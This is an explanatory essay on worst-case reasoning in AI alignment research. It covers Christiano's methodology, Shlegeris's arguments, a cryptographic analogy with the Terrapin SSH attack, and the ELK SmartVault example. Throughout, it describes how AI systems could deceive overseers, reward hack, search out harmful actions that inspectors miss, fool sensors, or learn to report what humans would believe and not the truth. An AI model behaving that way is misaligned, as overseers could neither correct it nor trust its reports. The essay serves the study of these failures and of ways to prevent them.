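# Worst-case solutions in AI alignment research: robustness to unknown conditions and the risk of impossibility

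## What does it mean to solve an alignment problem in the worst case?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Some work on the worst case, looking for methods that would still succeed if the things nobody yet knows about AI systems turned out unfavourably. "Worst case" here refers to the conditions under which a method has to work, not the worst outcome for the world.

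A worst-case solution is attractive because a method that works under the hardest conditions should also work under easier ones. But there may be no such method, in which case researchers would be attempting an impossible task. The importance of both considerations depends on which conditions are included, so "worst case" needs a careful definition.

### Alignment, training and egregious misalignment

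The best-known version of the approach comes from Paul Christiano, who led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and in 2021 founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit for theoretical alignment research. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what we want it to do. A misaligned system is trying to do something else, and his stock example is an AI that wants many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. On this definition, an AI that tries to help but does it badly is still aligned.

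Misalignment can arise because developers do not write an AI's behaviour by hand. They start with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They run the network on training examples, compute a loss (a number that measures how bad the outputs were), adjust each weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeat. Each round of this procedure, called gradient descent, replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L(θ) for the loss on the training examples and η for a small step size.

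That formula refers only to the training examples, so two networks with the same low loss can still behave quite differently on an input that neither has met. One may give helpful answers because it aims to help, and the other because helpful answers score well while people are checking. Developers can't distinguish them by loss alone. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports a similar problem in training environments for production models, where models that learned to "reward hack", or get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, became seriously misaligned well beyond the training tasks. The same essay describes what developers have met so far as the easy version of the problem. There is good evidence, then, that behaviour in training does not determine behaviour elsewhere, but little evidence about how much the two might differ in much more capable systems.

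Worst-case researchers hope to prevent some AI failures, not all of them. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano deliberately chooses a narrow target he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He compares this to unzipping a malicious file that makes the computer log keystrokes and send them to a remote server. He thinks well-written code should rule this out whatever the facts about compression turn out to be, and he has a similar intuition about an AI that searches for ingenious ways to harm its makers. He has no such intuition that a bridge should stay up even in the worst case, and his gut reaction is to wonder why that would be possible at all. AI law-breaking in general also seems to him hard to avoid.

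A commenter on the post objected that egregious misalignment is not a strange failure, since it is the default result of optimising strongly for almost anything. Christiano agreed that it is in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures, but replied that insecure software is also the default and programmers can still avoid particular gross failures. His claim is therefore an intuition about what good design can achieve, not a forecast that ordinary training will turn out well.

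### The definition in symbols

Most techniques against egregious misalignment depend on what Christiano calls empirical facts: what neural networks learn, how they generalise from their training examples, and how both change as the networks grow. Write t for one way these facts might turn out and T for the set of all the ways a researcher is willing to consider. Write a for an alignment method and f(a, t) for how well the method does if t holds. Let c be the lowest quality anyone would accept. Then:

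- a is acceptable in the worst case if f(a, t) ≥ c for every t in T;
- a is acceptable on average, under a stated probability distribution D over T, if the expected value of f(a, t) is at least c.

A researcher can also consider the typical case, which requires f(a, t) ≥ c only for the conditions that seem most likely in practice.

A method that passes in the worst case also passes on average, whatever the distribution, because the average of numbers that are all at least c is also at least c. The converse is false. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely conditions and the threshold c is 0.85. One method scores 1 in ninety-nine conditions and 0 in the last, so its average is 0.99 and its minimum is 0. Another scores 0.9 in every condition. Both pass on average, but only the second passes in the worst case. Which one a person should prefer depends on what a score of 0 means. The higher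 average is clearly better if a 0 means a bad product, but many people would accept a lower average to avoid a 0 that means an AI nobody can correct any more. Some theoretical alignment work uses the average-case standard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself states one current goal this way in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which requires an estimate's error to be small on average over random networks.

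The order of the choices also matters. A worst-case solution exists if there is some a such that, for every t in T, f(a, t) ≥ c. A reply under *My research methodology* states nearly the same claim, that there exists an alignment proposal that is safe in all plausible worlds. A weaker claim reverses the order and says that for every t there is some a that works. If only the weaker claim is true, researchers can still succeed, but they have to find out which t they are in before committing to a method. A method that measures t and then adapts counts as a single a, provided the measurement can be trusted under every t. Much of the disagreement between worst-case theorists and people who prefer to start from experiments is about these two claims.

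Whether a worst-case solution exists also depends on T. Adding conditions to T can lower a method's minimum but never raise it. If T includes a condition under which every method falls below c, the problem has no worst-case solution.

### Facts, inputs and opponents

The letter t can stand for quite different things, and people arguing about worst-case assumptions do not always mean the same one.

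In Christiano's research, the worst case mostly concerns what a model learns. A network that predicts video might represent the scene in terms of people and objects, as we do, or in terms that are lower-level or alien to us. An oversight method that relies on people inspecting the network's picture of the world may work well if its concepts resemble ours but fail if they don't, even when nobody is trying to subvert it.

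The unknown can also be the input a finished model receives. For example, a coding assistant might write safe code for every request in its test set but insert a security hole whenever a file contains one particular string. Its average performance across requests would be almost perfect but its worst-case performance would be terrible, and the developers might not find out until someone's file contained the string.

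The worst case can also be taken over an opponent's moves. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) describes a team of ten smart people inspecting the actions that an unaligned AI proposes. The AI will probably find something harmful that all ten miss, even if only a small fraction of the possible actions would be devastating, because it is searching for that fraction. With a capable opponent, the minimum of f is a fair prediction of what will happen.

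Gradient descent is not an opponent in this sense. Shlegeris argues that if half of the behaviours that training might produce were aligned, the chance of survival would be about half, since the training procedure is not trying to find the other half. The mere existence of rare, malign models therefore settles little, and it matters more how common they are. People who expect training to go badly because most of the available models are bad are making a claim about probabilities, and they should defend it as one. By contrast, a worst-case theorist who wants a method to work for every t in a set of facts about learning need not believe that the worst t is likely, and may have no opinion about which one holds.

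The cases overlap. An unfavourable fact about learning can produce a misaligned model, which is then an adversary with its own strategies. Shlegeris notes that a safeguard achieves little against such a model if it blocks only some of those strategies.

### Why the solution must be competitive

Not building the AI trivially satisfies the definition as it stands, since no deception then occurs under any t. A method that trains a system too weak to be useful satisfies it almost as easily. Christiano therefore asks for methods that are also competitive, meaning that they need little more computing power than training without them and produce systems that perform nearly as well.

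His reason, he told Filan, is that if AI is a very efficient way to get things done and nothing else comes close, people who dislike where things are heading have no good way to opt out, and agreeing to abstain together might be a very hard coordination problem. A less efficient safe method would go unused while others used the more efficient one. This is also a pessimistic assumption, but about politics. Shlegeris points out that researchers can look for competitive solutions without believing that useful global coordination around AI won't happen, because they want a method that works even if it doesn't.

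To say whether a method is competitive one needs something to compare it with, and in Christiano's methodology this is an "unaligned benchmark", an ordinary way to train a capable AI with no particular protection against misalignment. His example has these parts:

1. A model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after the AI takes given actions.
2. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and another model learns to predict the ratings.
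3. The AI searches for plans whose predicted videos would earn high ratings.

A proposed alignment method then has to perform about as well as the benchmark, using about the same resources. Christiano rejects a proposal if he can tell a plausible story in which it ends in egregious misalignment or is uncompetitive. In the notation above, one could set f(a, t) to 1 when the method avoids egregious misalignment under t and uses at most some agreed multiple of the benchmark's resources, and to 0 otherwise.

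Theory may show that alignment multiplies the cost of an AI system by only a bounded factor, but Christiano says "it really matters whether it's 1.01 or 101 as expensive", and he expects that researchers can find out only by measuring it. So even a worst-case method will probably depend on some experimental measurements.

### How plausible is plausible?

Christiano's working test is less precise than the formula. He wants algorithms for which he and his colleagues cannot tell any plausible story of failure, so whether an algorithm passes depends partly on what they can imagine. When a commenter pointed out the difference between "no such story exists" and "we cannot think of one", he replied that it would hardly matter until somebody had an algorithm that passed even the second, easier test, which felt a long way off in 2021.

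Another commenter on *My research methodology* tried to place the approach on a five-level scale based on when a researcher is satisfied with a scheme. The scale refers to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

| Level | The researcher is satisfied when | Whom the commenter had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | there is a story about how the scheme works | many AI labs in practice |
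| Typical-case | after a hard search for failures, failure does not seem the most likely outcome | the better labs, with large and respected safety teams |
| Worst-case | after a hard search, no plausible failure comes to mind | Christiano |
| Ordinary paranoia | after a hard search, no logically and physically possible failure comes to mind | nobody in particular |
| Security mindset | ordinary paranoia finds nothing, and there is also an explicit argument from concrete, highly likely premises that the scheme will not fail | MIRI |

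The commenter then asked what "plausible" means, which is the question of how large T is. If nearly any story counts as plausible, the worst-case level becomes ordinary paranoia, and if only likely stories count, it returns to the typical case.

Christiano answered that he does not see worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia as very different, because plausibility is a spectrum. He thinks it is fine if the most plausible remaining failure becomes less and less plausible over the years, as long as researchers end up with one that is obviously far-fetched. He sees the security mindset as a later stage of the same process. After a long and fruitless search for failure stories, researchers can start to ask why such stories seem impossible and try to turn the answer into an argument. He expects experiments to increasingly take over from theory as this process continues.

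In practice, Christiano's bar for a failure story is low. He counts a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't, and he checks by adding details and seeing whether they contradict each other or anything known about the world. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the general approach but doubted that he could apply it himself. One can nearly always say that a model picked up a habit that worked in every situation its designers considered and fails in one they did not. Shah could not tell what ruled that story out while admitting Christiano's own. Christiano agreed that the choice takes discretion. He wants to know what the habit is and why it leads to disaster, but he stops adding details at some point because nobody can specify a whole network. This leaves T imprecise, so two careful people could disagree about whether a given method has passed.

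### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by their worst case. Quicksort, a standard way to sort a list, needs about 28 million comparisons on average for a million items in random order. Its simplest version needs about 500 billion if the list is already sorted. Merge sort, another standard method, never needs more than about 20 million. Quicksort's average can mislead because it assumes that every ordering is equally likely, which makes a sorted list extremely rare, whereas in practice people often sort lists that are already in order.

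Cryptographers make pessimistic assumptions too. In Shlegeris's account, the inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody is listening. Christiano is encouraged by how the field developed. He suggests that its early method amounted to telling stories about how someone might learn something about your secret, and precise definitions came only gradually. One of them is semantic security, which requires, roughly, that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper no usable information about its content beyond its length. In the comments, Wei Dai asked why the comparison had not made Christiano more pessimistic, given how often cryptographic security analyses turn out to be wrong. Christiano replied that, as he understood it, such proofs rule out large classes of attack and nobody expects them to rule out every attack. He also expected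 that a layperson with some theoretical background could describe attacks that a typical proof leaves open. A worst-case guarantee likewise covers only the set of cases it is stated for.

Alignment research took an attitude from computer security as well as a technique. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's description of the security mindset as "thinking about how things can be made to fail", and applies the idea to AI because a system smarter than its designers may find ways to pursue its objective that they never foresaw. In a pair of 2017 essays, Yudkowsky argued that ordinary paranoia, which consists of imagining attacks and blocking them, does not keep a system secure, and that deeper skills are necessary. The top two levels of the commenter's scale are named after this distinction.

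In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that most fields, including machine learning, are unlike computer security. He says that a model in training does not face adversaries to the same extent as a computer system. He considers raising children a closer comparison, and nobody brings a security mindset to that. His objection has some force against people who treat the training process as an enemy, but much less against Christiano's version, which is concerned with our ignorance of what training produces. Christiano has also said that he is not fully convinced by the analogy with security.

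His 2021 post turned the attitude into a research procedure: alternate between proposing an algorithm and looking for a story about how it fails. Shlegeris published his essay later that year because he thought people in the field kept mixing up different reasons for pessimism. Only days before, he had caught himself confusing an adversary with bad luck.

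## Why prepare for the worst case if it is unlikely?

Shlegeris uses public-key cryptography to explain why it can make sense to prepare for unlikely conditions, even though this can seem like wasted effort. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper was listening. If a critic called that assumption unrealistically pessimistic, the inventors would agree that usually nobody is listening.

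A constant eavesdropper is nonetheless simple to reason about, and the work is useful whether or not the cryptographers find a method. If they find one, it also protects people in every less hostile situation. If they become convinced that none exists, they have learned that people who want privacy must find some other way to keep eavesdroppers off the line.

Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers often make pessimistic assumptions for this reason. One of his examples is relaxed adversarial training, a proposal to train a model against descriptions of situations in which it would misbehave, when nobody can produce the situations themselves. People who design such schemes assume they will have no interpretability tools, meaning tools for working out what a network is doing from its internals. They don't really expect to lack these tools, but they want a scheme that works with or without them.

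Computer scientists value worst-case guarantees for similar reasons. Roughgarden (2020) points out in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* that users of an algorithm with a good guarantee don't need to understand which inputs matter most in their application. These guarantees therefore suit general-purpose code, such as a programming language's default sorting routine, whose author cannot know what people will sort. Someone designing an alignment method for networks that nobody has trained yet faces much the same uncertainty.

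### Why nobody needs to know the probabilities

One line of arithmetic confirms that a method which passes in the worst case also passes on average. Let p(t) be the probability of condition t. If f(a, t), the quality of method a under t, is at least the threshold c for every t in T, then

expected quality = Σ p(t) f(a, t) ≥ Σ p(t) c = c.

The inequality holds for each term separately, and the last step requires only that the probabilities add up to 1, so the result holds whatever probabilities a researcher assigns. Two researchers who disagree completely about how networks generalise can therefore agree that the method is acceptable. They may still disagree about whether it is the best one available, because another method could have a higher expected quality under one researcher's probabilities.

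The converse is false, as the earlier example of a hundred equally likely conditions showed. The method that scored 1 in ninety-nine of them and 0 in the last averaged 0.99, but only because the bad condition had a probability of 0.01. If that probability is really 0.2, the same method averages 0.8.

Designers can make this worse by relying on the probabilities they assumed. *Distributional Analysis* (2020), a chapter of the same book, compares this to overfitting: an algorithm tuned to one distribution may depend on that distribution's details, and its guarantees may not hold if the assumption is wrong. The chapter recommends average-case analysis when people understand the distribution well, for example from plenty of recent, representative data. Nobody has such data about AI systems more capable than any yet built.

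### An invented choice between two methods

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose training can turn out in only two ways: models either generalise honestly or learn to exploit their evaluators' mistakes. If they generalise honestly, a model trained to give true answers where people can check them also does so where they can't. Method A has a 0.99 chance of success if models generalise honestly but only a 0.05 chance if they exploit mistakes. Method B has a 0.9 chance either way.

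If p is the probability of honest generalisation, A's overall chance of success is

0.99p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.94p.

This exceeds 0.9 only when p is above 0.85/0.94, or about 90%.

| Probability of honest generalisation | Method A succeeds | Method B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.1% | 90% |
| 95% | 94.3% | 90% |
| 90% | 89.6% | 90% |
| 70% | 70.8% | 90% |
| 50% | 52.0% | 90% |

The arithmetic above implies that B is safe to choose without knowing p, whereas the case for A depends on an estimate of p that must be both high and right. It does not imply that one should always prefer the method with the better worst case, because someone who is justifiably 95% sure of honest generalisation should choose A.

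A can beat B by at most 0.09 but can fall short of it by as much as 0.85, so A is worth choosing only if the odds of honest generalisation are better than about 9.4 to 1, a probability of about 90%. A researcher who can't decide whether the probability is 99% or 70%, and weights the two equally, is in effect 84.5% confident and should choose B.

A trustworthy experiment would improve on both choices by showing which case held. Developers could then use A after a good result and B after a bad one. Their chance of success would be 0.99p + 0.9(1 − p), which is 98.1% when p is 90%. But models that exploit their evaluators' mistakes might also exploit the mistakes of whoever runs the experiment.

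The example also assumes that B exists. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who commented on Shlegeris's essay, expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible.

### Harder cases and different cases

Assuming an eavesdropper who reads every message is convenient because that person can do whatever someone who reads only some of the messages can, by ignoring the rest. A method that keeps the secret from the first eavesdropper therefore keeps it from the second. In symbols, T contains a condition t* such that f(a, t) ≥ f(a, t*) for every t in T, so a method that works under t* also works under every other condition in T.

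Many pessimistic assumptions lack this property. Reading every message and replacing a message are different abilities, and an attacker can have either without the other. In the simplest public-key schemes, two people send each other their public keys over an open line. This is secure against someone who only listens, but an attacker who substitutes their own keys can read everything that follows, and the two people won't notice unless they can check whose keys they received.

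Shlegeris's assumption about interpretability tools has the property, because researchers who have a tool can leave it unused. Other cases in alignment are less clear. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) looks for ways to get a model to report what it knows, and tests proposals on an imagined model that reasons by a single tidy statistical procedure. Real networks will be much messier. Christiano, Cotra and Xu doubt that the mess would make honest reporting easier and suspect that it would make it harder.

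If they are right, a proposal that fails on the tidy model is probably no good, but a proposal that succeeds there has only passed a first test. The tidy model is not a worst case that includes the messy ones, so the arithmetic does not imply that a proposal that works on it will also work on them. Christiano accepts this in *My research methodology*. He thinks a scheme could well work for simple kinds of reasoning and fail for complex ones, in which case he would study the complex ones next.

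### What the security proofs for SSH left out

The guarantee also depends on the true conditions being in T. If they are outside T with probability q, and the method may score 0 there, the guaranteed expected quality falls from c to (1 − q)c. For c = 0.9, that is 0.855 if q is 5% and 0.45 if q is 50%. So a worst-case solution removes the need to estimate probabilities within T, but q still has to be estimated, which is particularly hard because many of the conditions outside T are ones nobody thought of.

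Computer engineer Wei Dai, who developed the cryptographic library Crypto++, had become more pessimistic about alignment because of cryptography's record of faulty security analyses. In the comments under *My research methodology*, Christiano said he might become more pessimistic too if he walked through concrete cases where the errors were subtle and surprising. But in his experience, practical systems remained insecure mostly because people normally don't care very much about security.

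He then suggested a test. Administrators use a protocol called SSH to log in to remote computers and run them. One could compare a published security model of SSH with a modern implementation and see which of four descriptions fitted:

1. The security proof has no material weakness.
2. People already know of a material weakness.
3. An interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.
4. An expert could find one with significant effort.

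Christiano guessed the second. If that was wrong, he expected the third, because he thought the weakness would be too obvious to publish unless somebody also had a working attack.

In December 2023, Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk disclosed a flaw in SSH that is relevant to this question, in *Terrapin Attack*. An SSH connection opens with a handshake, a series of unencrypted messages in which the two computers agree on keys. Each computer counts the messages it has sent and received, starting from 0. Once encryption begins, every packet carries a code computed from its contents and its number. If an attacker deletes a packet, the two counts no longer match, so the next code fails the check and the connection breaks.

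But SSH did not reset the counts to 0 when encryption began, and the signature that protects the handshake covered only some of its messages. An attacker between the two computers could exploit both flaws. If the server has sent three handshake messages, its first encrypted packet will be number 3. The attacker adds an extra message to the handshake, so the client has received four and expects packet 4 next. The attacker then deletes packet 3. When packet 4 arrives, its number matches what the client expects, and neither computer detects the loss. An attacker could use this to turn off, for example, a new protection against guessing what a user is typing from the timing of the packets. In a scan of the internet, the researchers found that 71.6% of SSH servers supported at least one vulnerable encryption mode.

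Cryptographers had already proved those modes secure. Bäumer and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the proofs' assumption that both counters are 0 when encryption starts, which is false for the affected modes. Even a careful reader could have missed this, because one of the papers omitted the relevant pseudocode, which appeared in a separate work by one of its authors.

This looks most like Christiano's fourth possibility. Developers of OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, had not expected the attack either. Miller writes in *Terrapin attack and strict kex* that "we all thought it was safe." Christiano's guess is still partly right, because people had known for years about attacks that the proofs did not address, such as one based on keystroke timing. Dai had even described a theoretical attack on some of SSH's older encryption modes. Terrapin is more troubling for anyone who relies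 on such proofs, because it defeats the property that the earlier authors thought they had proved, that messages arrive complete and in order.

Other protocols have had similar trouble. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes review fifteen years of their own criticisms of security proofs. They criticize proofs, including one for Bluetooth, that rely on deficient descriptions of a protocol. They also criticize definitions of security that are inadequate because, for example, they ignore side channels, which are incidental signs, such as how long a calculation takes, that reveal a device's secrets.

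Bäumer (2024) notes in *Terrapin Attack*, a set of conference slides, that the SSH proofs hold again once both computers apply a countermeasure called "strict kex", which resets the counters and so makes the false assumption true. An older analysis by Cadé and Blanchet holds even without this fix. Their verification software could not track counters, so their model left the counters under the attacker's control, which happened to be a worse assumption than the truth. Under that assumption, they proved only that the client could verify the server's identity and that the session key stayed secret, and Terrapin breaks neither property.

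A commenter on Shlegeris's essay argued that worst-case reasoning helps with unknown dangers because it forces people to go through all the ways a system might fail. It probably does help, but several groups of experts took a similar approach to SSH and missed the counters, even though the protocol has a written specification. Nobody has a comparable specification of what a large neural network learns. SSH also changed over time. The vulnerable modes dated from 2012 and 2013, and some of the older ones were unaffected. AI developers change their systems much more often.

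Dai asked what Christiano would want before anyone let an AI built on such a method become superintelligent. Christiano's answer included proofs of whatever properties people can prove, and demonstrations of how the system could fail if a key claim were wrong. He would also want people to change the training procedure in ways that seem as bad as possible while still preserving the argument for alignment, and then test the result extensively. These tests could expose a mistaken assumption like the one about the counters, but they would be less useful against a danger the testers had not imagined.

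### The price of a worst-case solution

Encryption now takes so little time and computing power that people use it without asking whether anyone is listening. If encrypting a message took an hour, people would send most messages unprotected, and encryption would do little for privacy, however strong it was.

The same problem affects the invented example. Suppose method B costs so much that only 40% of developers use it and the rest use A. If models exploit their evaluators' mistakes, the average chance of success across developers is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 39%, even though B's guarantee still holds for everyone who uses it. Christiano requires methods to be competitive for this reason.

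Even an easy solution takes time to spread. The countermeasure to Terrapin works with existing software. The researchers had told 33 vendors about the flaw by November 2023, before making it public, and 28 of them had released patches by February 2024. A scan on 5 January 2024, less than three weeks after the announcement, suggested that more than 3.4 million of the over 15 million servers on the open internet had the fix.

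### Why AI may leave too little time to adapt

SSH's developers could repair the protocol after outsiders found the flaw. Makers of most products can also fix unforeseen problems after they appear, so they rarely need a method that works in every conceivable case. Christiano and colleagues fear that AI developers will not have this option. They think an alignment method that works for AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, leaving people too little time to develop a new one.

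Researchers who prepare for the worst case worry about methods that work only as long as AI systems cannot outsmart people. For example, developers might check on a system by installing more cameras and sensors. This could work well for years, then fail once the system could make plans that fooled every camera and sensor. The failure would be hard to study in advance because no existing system would be capable of it, and clear warnings might appear only when the danger was very close. Rapid progress in AI would leave even less time to respond.

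In the invented example, the probability of honest generalisation may differ between generations of models. Developers who are rightly 97% confident about this year's models will choose A, and it will probably work, which gives them a reason to use it again. If the probability for the next generation is 60%, A's chance of success drops from about 96% to about 61%, and they may not learn of the change until A fails. Developers who use B do not need to notice the change.

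The value of preparing for the worst case depends on whether alignment methods fail suddenly. If they get worse gradually and visibly as models improve, developers can repair them as they go and have less need for a solution that covers every case. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that the problems they study may never arise. They describe a plausible way people could run out of time, but do not measure how likely it is.

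### Other reasons for pessimism

People also assume the worst for reasons unrelated to whether a solution carries over to easier cases. Shlegeris separates several of these reasons because each calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. Mary Phuong, commenting on his essay, proposed a simpler distinction between when to believe that things will go badly and when to concentrate effort on the worlds where they do. The cryptographer's argument concerns only effort, so someone can accept it and still expect everything to turn out well.

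If an opponent is looking for the worst case, that is a reason to expect it, even if it would rarely happen by chance. For example, an unaligned AI might search for harmful actions that its inspectors will miss. To dispute this, a critic has to argue that the AI is not searching, that no such actions exist, or that they are too hard to find. Evidence that such actions are rare is not enough, because a search can still find them.

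A commenter with software engineering experience observed that users can find a program's corner cases without trying to break it, because people who push towards a goal tend to end up in unusual situations. The commenter compared this to linear programming, which finds the best point within a set of straight-line limits. For almost any goal, that point lies at a corner of the permitted region. Users who are odd in one respect are also more likely to be odd in others, so strange combinations come up more often than a designer would expect if they assumed each oddity was independent.

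Another reason to expect a bad outcome is that most of the available options may be bad. Shlegeris cites the claim by Hubinger and colleagues that there are more paths to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, than to robust alignment. The proper reply to a sceptic is to argue about how common the bad options are, since gradient descent is not an opponent that seeks out bad options.

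Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, pointed to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own plans. This justifies lowering all estimates of success, but it doesn't help in choosing which dangers to study.

Many small risks can add up to a large one. Shlegeris does not think it very likely that a terrorist will infiltrate the workers who label an AI's training data and poison the data. But he guesses that about a hundred scenarios are equally plausible, and a good outcome may require that none of them happens. As an illustration, if the scenarios were independent and each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5%. At 1% each, it would be about 63%. The commenter with the software experience had seen this effect at a mortgage company whose application used a dozen outside services. Each service worked at least 95%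 of the time, but the application was often down. If the failures were independent and each service worked exactly 95% of the time, all twelve would be up together only 54% of the time.

No single scenario on the list is likely, but it may still be worth some people's time to go down the list and prevent each one. Unlike a worst-case theorist, they would not need a single method that covers everything.

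### Where extra effort does the most good

The last of Shlegeris's reasons is about effort alone. He suggests picturing humanity's chance of success as a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Let x be the amount of alignment progress people make minus the difficulty of the problem, and let the chance of success be

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The benefit of a little more progress is the slope of this curve:

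dp/dx = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))² = p(1 − p).

At p = 50%, the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At p = 1% or p = 99%, it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Progress that raised x by 0.1 would add about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success if the odds were even, but only about 0.1 points if success were almost certain or almost impossible.

People who think disaster is unlikely should therefore work on situations worse than they expect, and Shlegeris believes many prominent alignment researchers do so for roughly this reason. People who think disaster is likely should instead work on situations better than they expect. Shlegeris finds this attitude in a dialogue by Yudkowsky, where a security-minded character declines to help a careless project because small improvements would barely change its chances of success.

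So the logistic argument favours working on the middle of the curve rather than the worst case, because effort does as little good in a world where alignment is nearly hopeless as in one where it is nearly assured. The cryptographer's argument still applies to the hardest condition in T, however small the chance of success there, because the aim is a method that also works in every other condition.

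The likelihood of each kind of world also matters. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 95% chance of being in a world where success is 99% likely, and a 5% chance of being in one where success is 50% likely. Progress that helps only in the safer world is worth 0.95 × 0.0099, or about 0.0094 per unit. Progress that helps only in the uncertain world is worth 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125 per unit. Progress for the less likely world is still worth more, but by less than the slopes alone (0.25 and 0.0099) would suggest.

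Steinhardt liked the illustration but did not think it singled out 50%. If everyone else were working on worlds with a 50% chance of disaster and nobody on worlds with a 90% chance, one should probably work on the 90% worlds. Early work on a neglected problem is often the most productive, and the slope of the curve does not capture this.

Steinhardt also thought the problem might well be more tractable where the danger is lower. The slope at a 10% chance of disaster is 0.09, so if a year of work there produced three times as much progress as a year at 50%, it would do slightly more good (0.27 against 0.25). Many ideas, skills and organisations are also useful in more than one world. He saw this as a reason to choose problems that are tractable and relevant whichever world we are in, provided few others are working on them. He did not think it outweighed everything else, but suspected it explained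 some of the difference between his approach and Shlegeris's.

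## How is worst-case research done, and can it be quicker than experiment?

Christiano thinks worst-case research may be easier to do than research on a single condition, although Steinhardt's advice to choose tractable problems seems to count against it. A method that works under every condition is harder to find than one that works under a single condition, but Christiano can reject a method with one believable story about how it fails, and he can invent that story without building anything.

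### The builder-breaker game

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker, though one person can play both parts. They play it on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to get a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the model.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way the model and the world might be in which the proposal could fail.
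3. The builder says what a well-trained model would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes something bad that the same training might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible, either by asking for details until two of them conflict or by showing that training would produce the good behaviour after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder needs a new proposal. Both sides start with rough ideas, because the breaker prefers to defeat a whole family of methods and the builder adds detail only when the breaker gets stuck. They can leave out details they could supply on request, as a mathematician leaves routine steps out of a proof.

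Two outcomes would end the game. The players might develop a method for which nobody can find a failure story despite trying hard, which they would then test in practice. Or they might find a hard case that defeats every method they can think of and makes them doubt that the problem has a solution. Christiano would count that as a success too, because it could reveal which extra assumptions about AI any working method needs.

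A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that computer scientists use the same loop to write programs automatically. In the notation used earlier, the goal is a method a with f(a, t) ≥ c for every condition t in T. T is too large to consider all at once, so the players keep a short list S of the failures found so far:

1. Choose any a, and start with S empty.
2. Look for a t in T with f(a, t) < c. If there is none, a is a worst-case solution.
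3. Otherwise add t to S, and look for a new a that works for everything in S. If there is none, no worst-case solution exists, because S is part of T.
4. Go back to step 2.

Nobody has to think about all methods and all conditions together. A computer can carry out step 2 exhaustively for a small program, but in alignment people have to rely on their imagination.

### The SmartVault

The running example in the ELK work is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them.

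The AI works like Christiano's unaligned benchmark, choosing the actions whose predicted video people would rate most highly. The model that predicts the video is called the predictor.

This procedure rewards the AI when the diamond looks safe on video. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera. People who see only the video will rate the outcome highly, so training encourages the AI to let the thief tape up the photograph.

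The predictor's internal calculations must somehow reflect the photograph, because otherwise the predictor could not predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the thief leaves with the real one. The builder wants to extract that information. One way is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

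People can give reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the builder first proposes training the reporter on easy scenarios, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers correctly there will also answer honestly in harder scenarios.

### Two reporters with the same loss

In the breaker's test case, the predictor and the people both make inferences using a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that one variable's probabilities depend on another's value. Someone who knows the values of a few variables, such as what the camera has shown, can calculate probabilities for the rest.

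The two nets contain different variables. The predictor's net might have one for each point in space, recording what is there. The person's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms, for example by finding which points in space contain diamond and checking whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

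Write z for the values of the predictor's variables and v for the video and actions. The direct translator answers D(z) and the human simulator answers H(v). The training labels come from people looking at v, so they are also H(v). In the easy scenarios people are always right, so D(z) = H(v) on every training example and the two reporters have the same loss:

L(D) = L(H).

They differ only when tampering would fool a person. That is when the owner needs an honest answer, and the training data contain no such cases.

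Labelling mistakes make the problem harder. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 examples, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,990, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues assume there are no mistakes, partly because the problem is hard enough without them.

The breaker only has to show that training might produce the human simulator, because the builder is looking for a method that works whatever the model learns. But the breaker must also show that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it "knows" better. Christiano and colleagues therefore avoid borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.

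### Three attempts at better training data

The builder next looks for training examples on which the human simulator would do worse. One idea is to have a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video truthfully.

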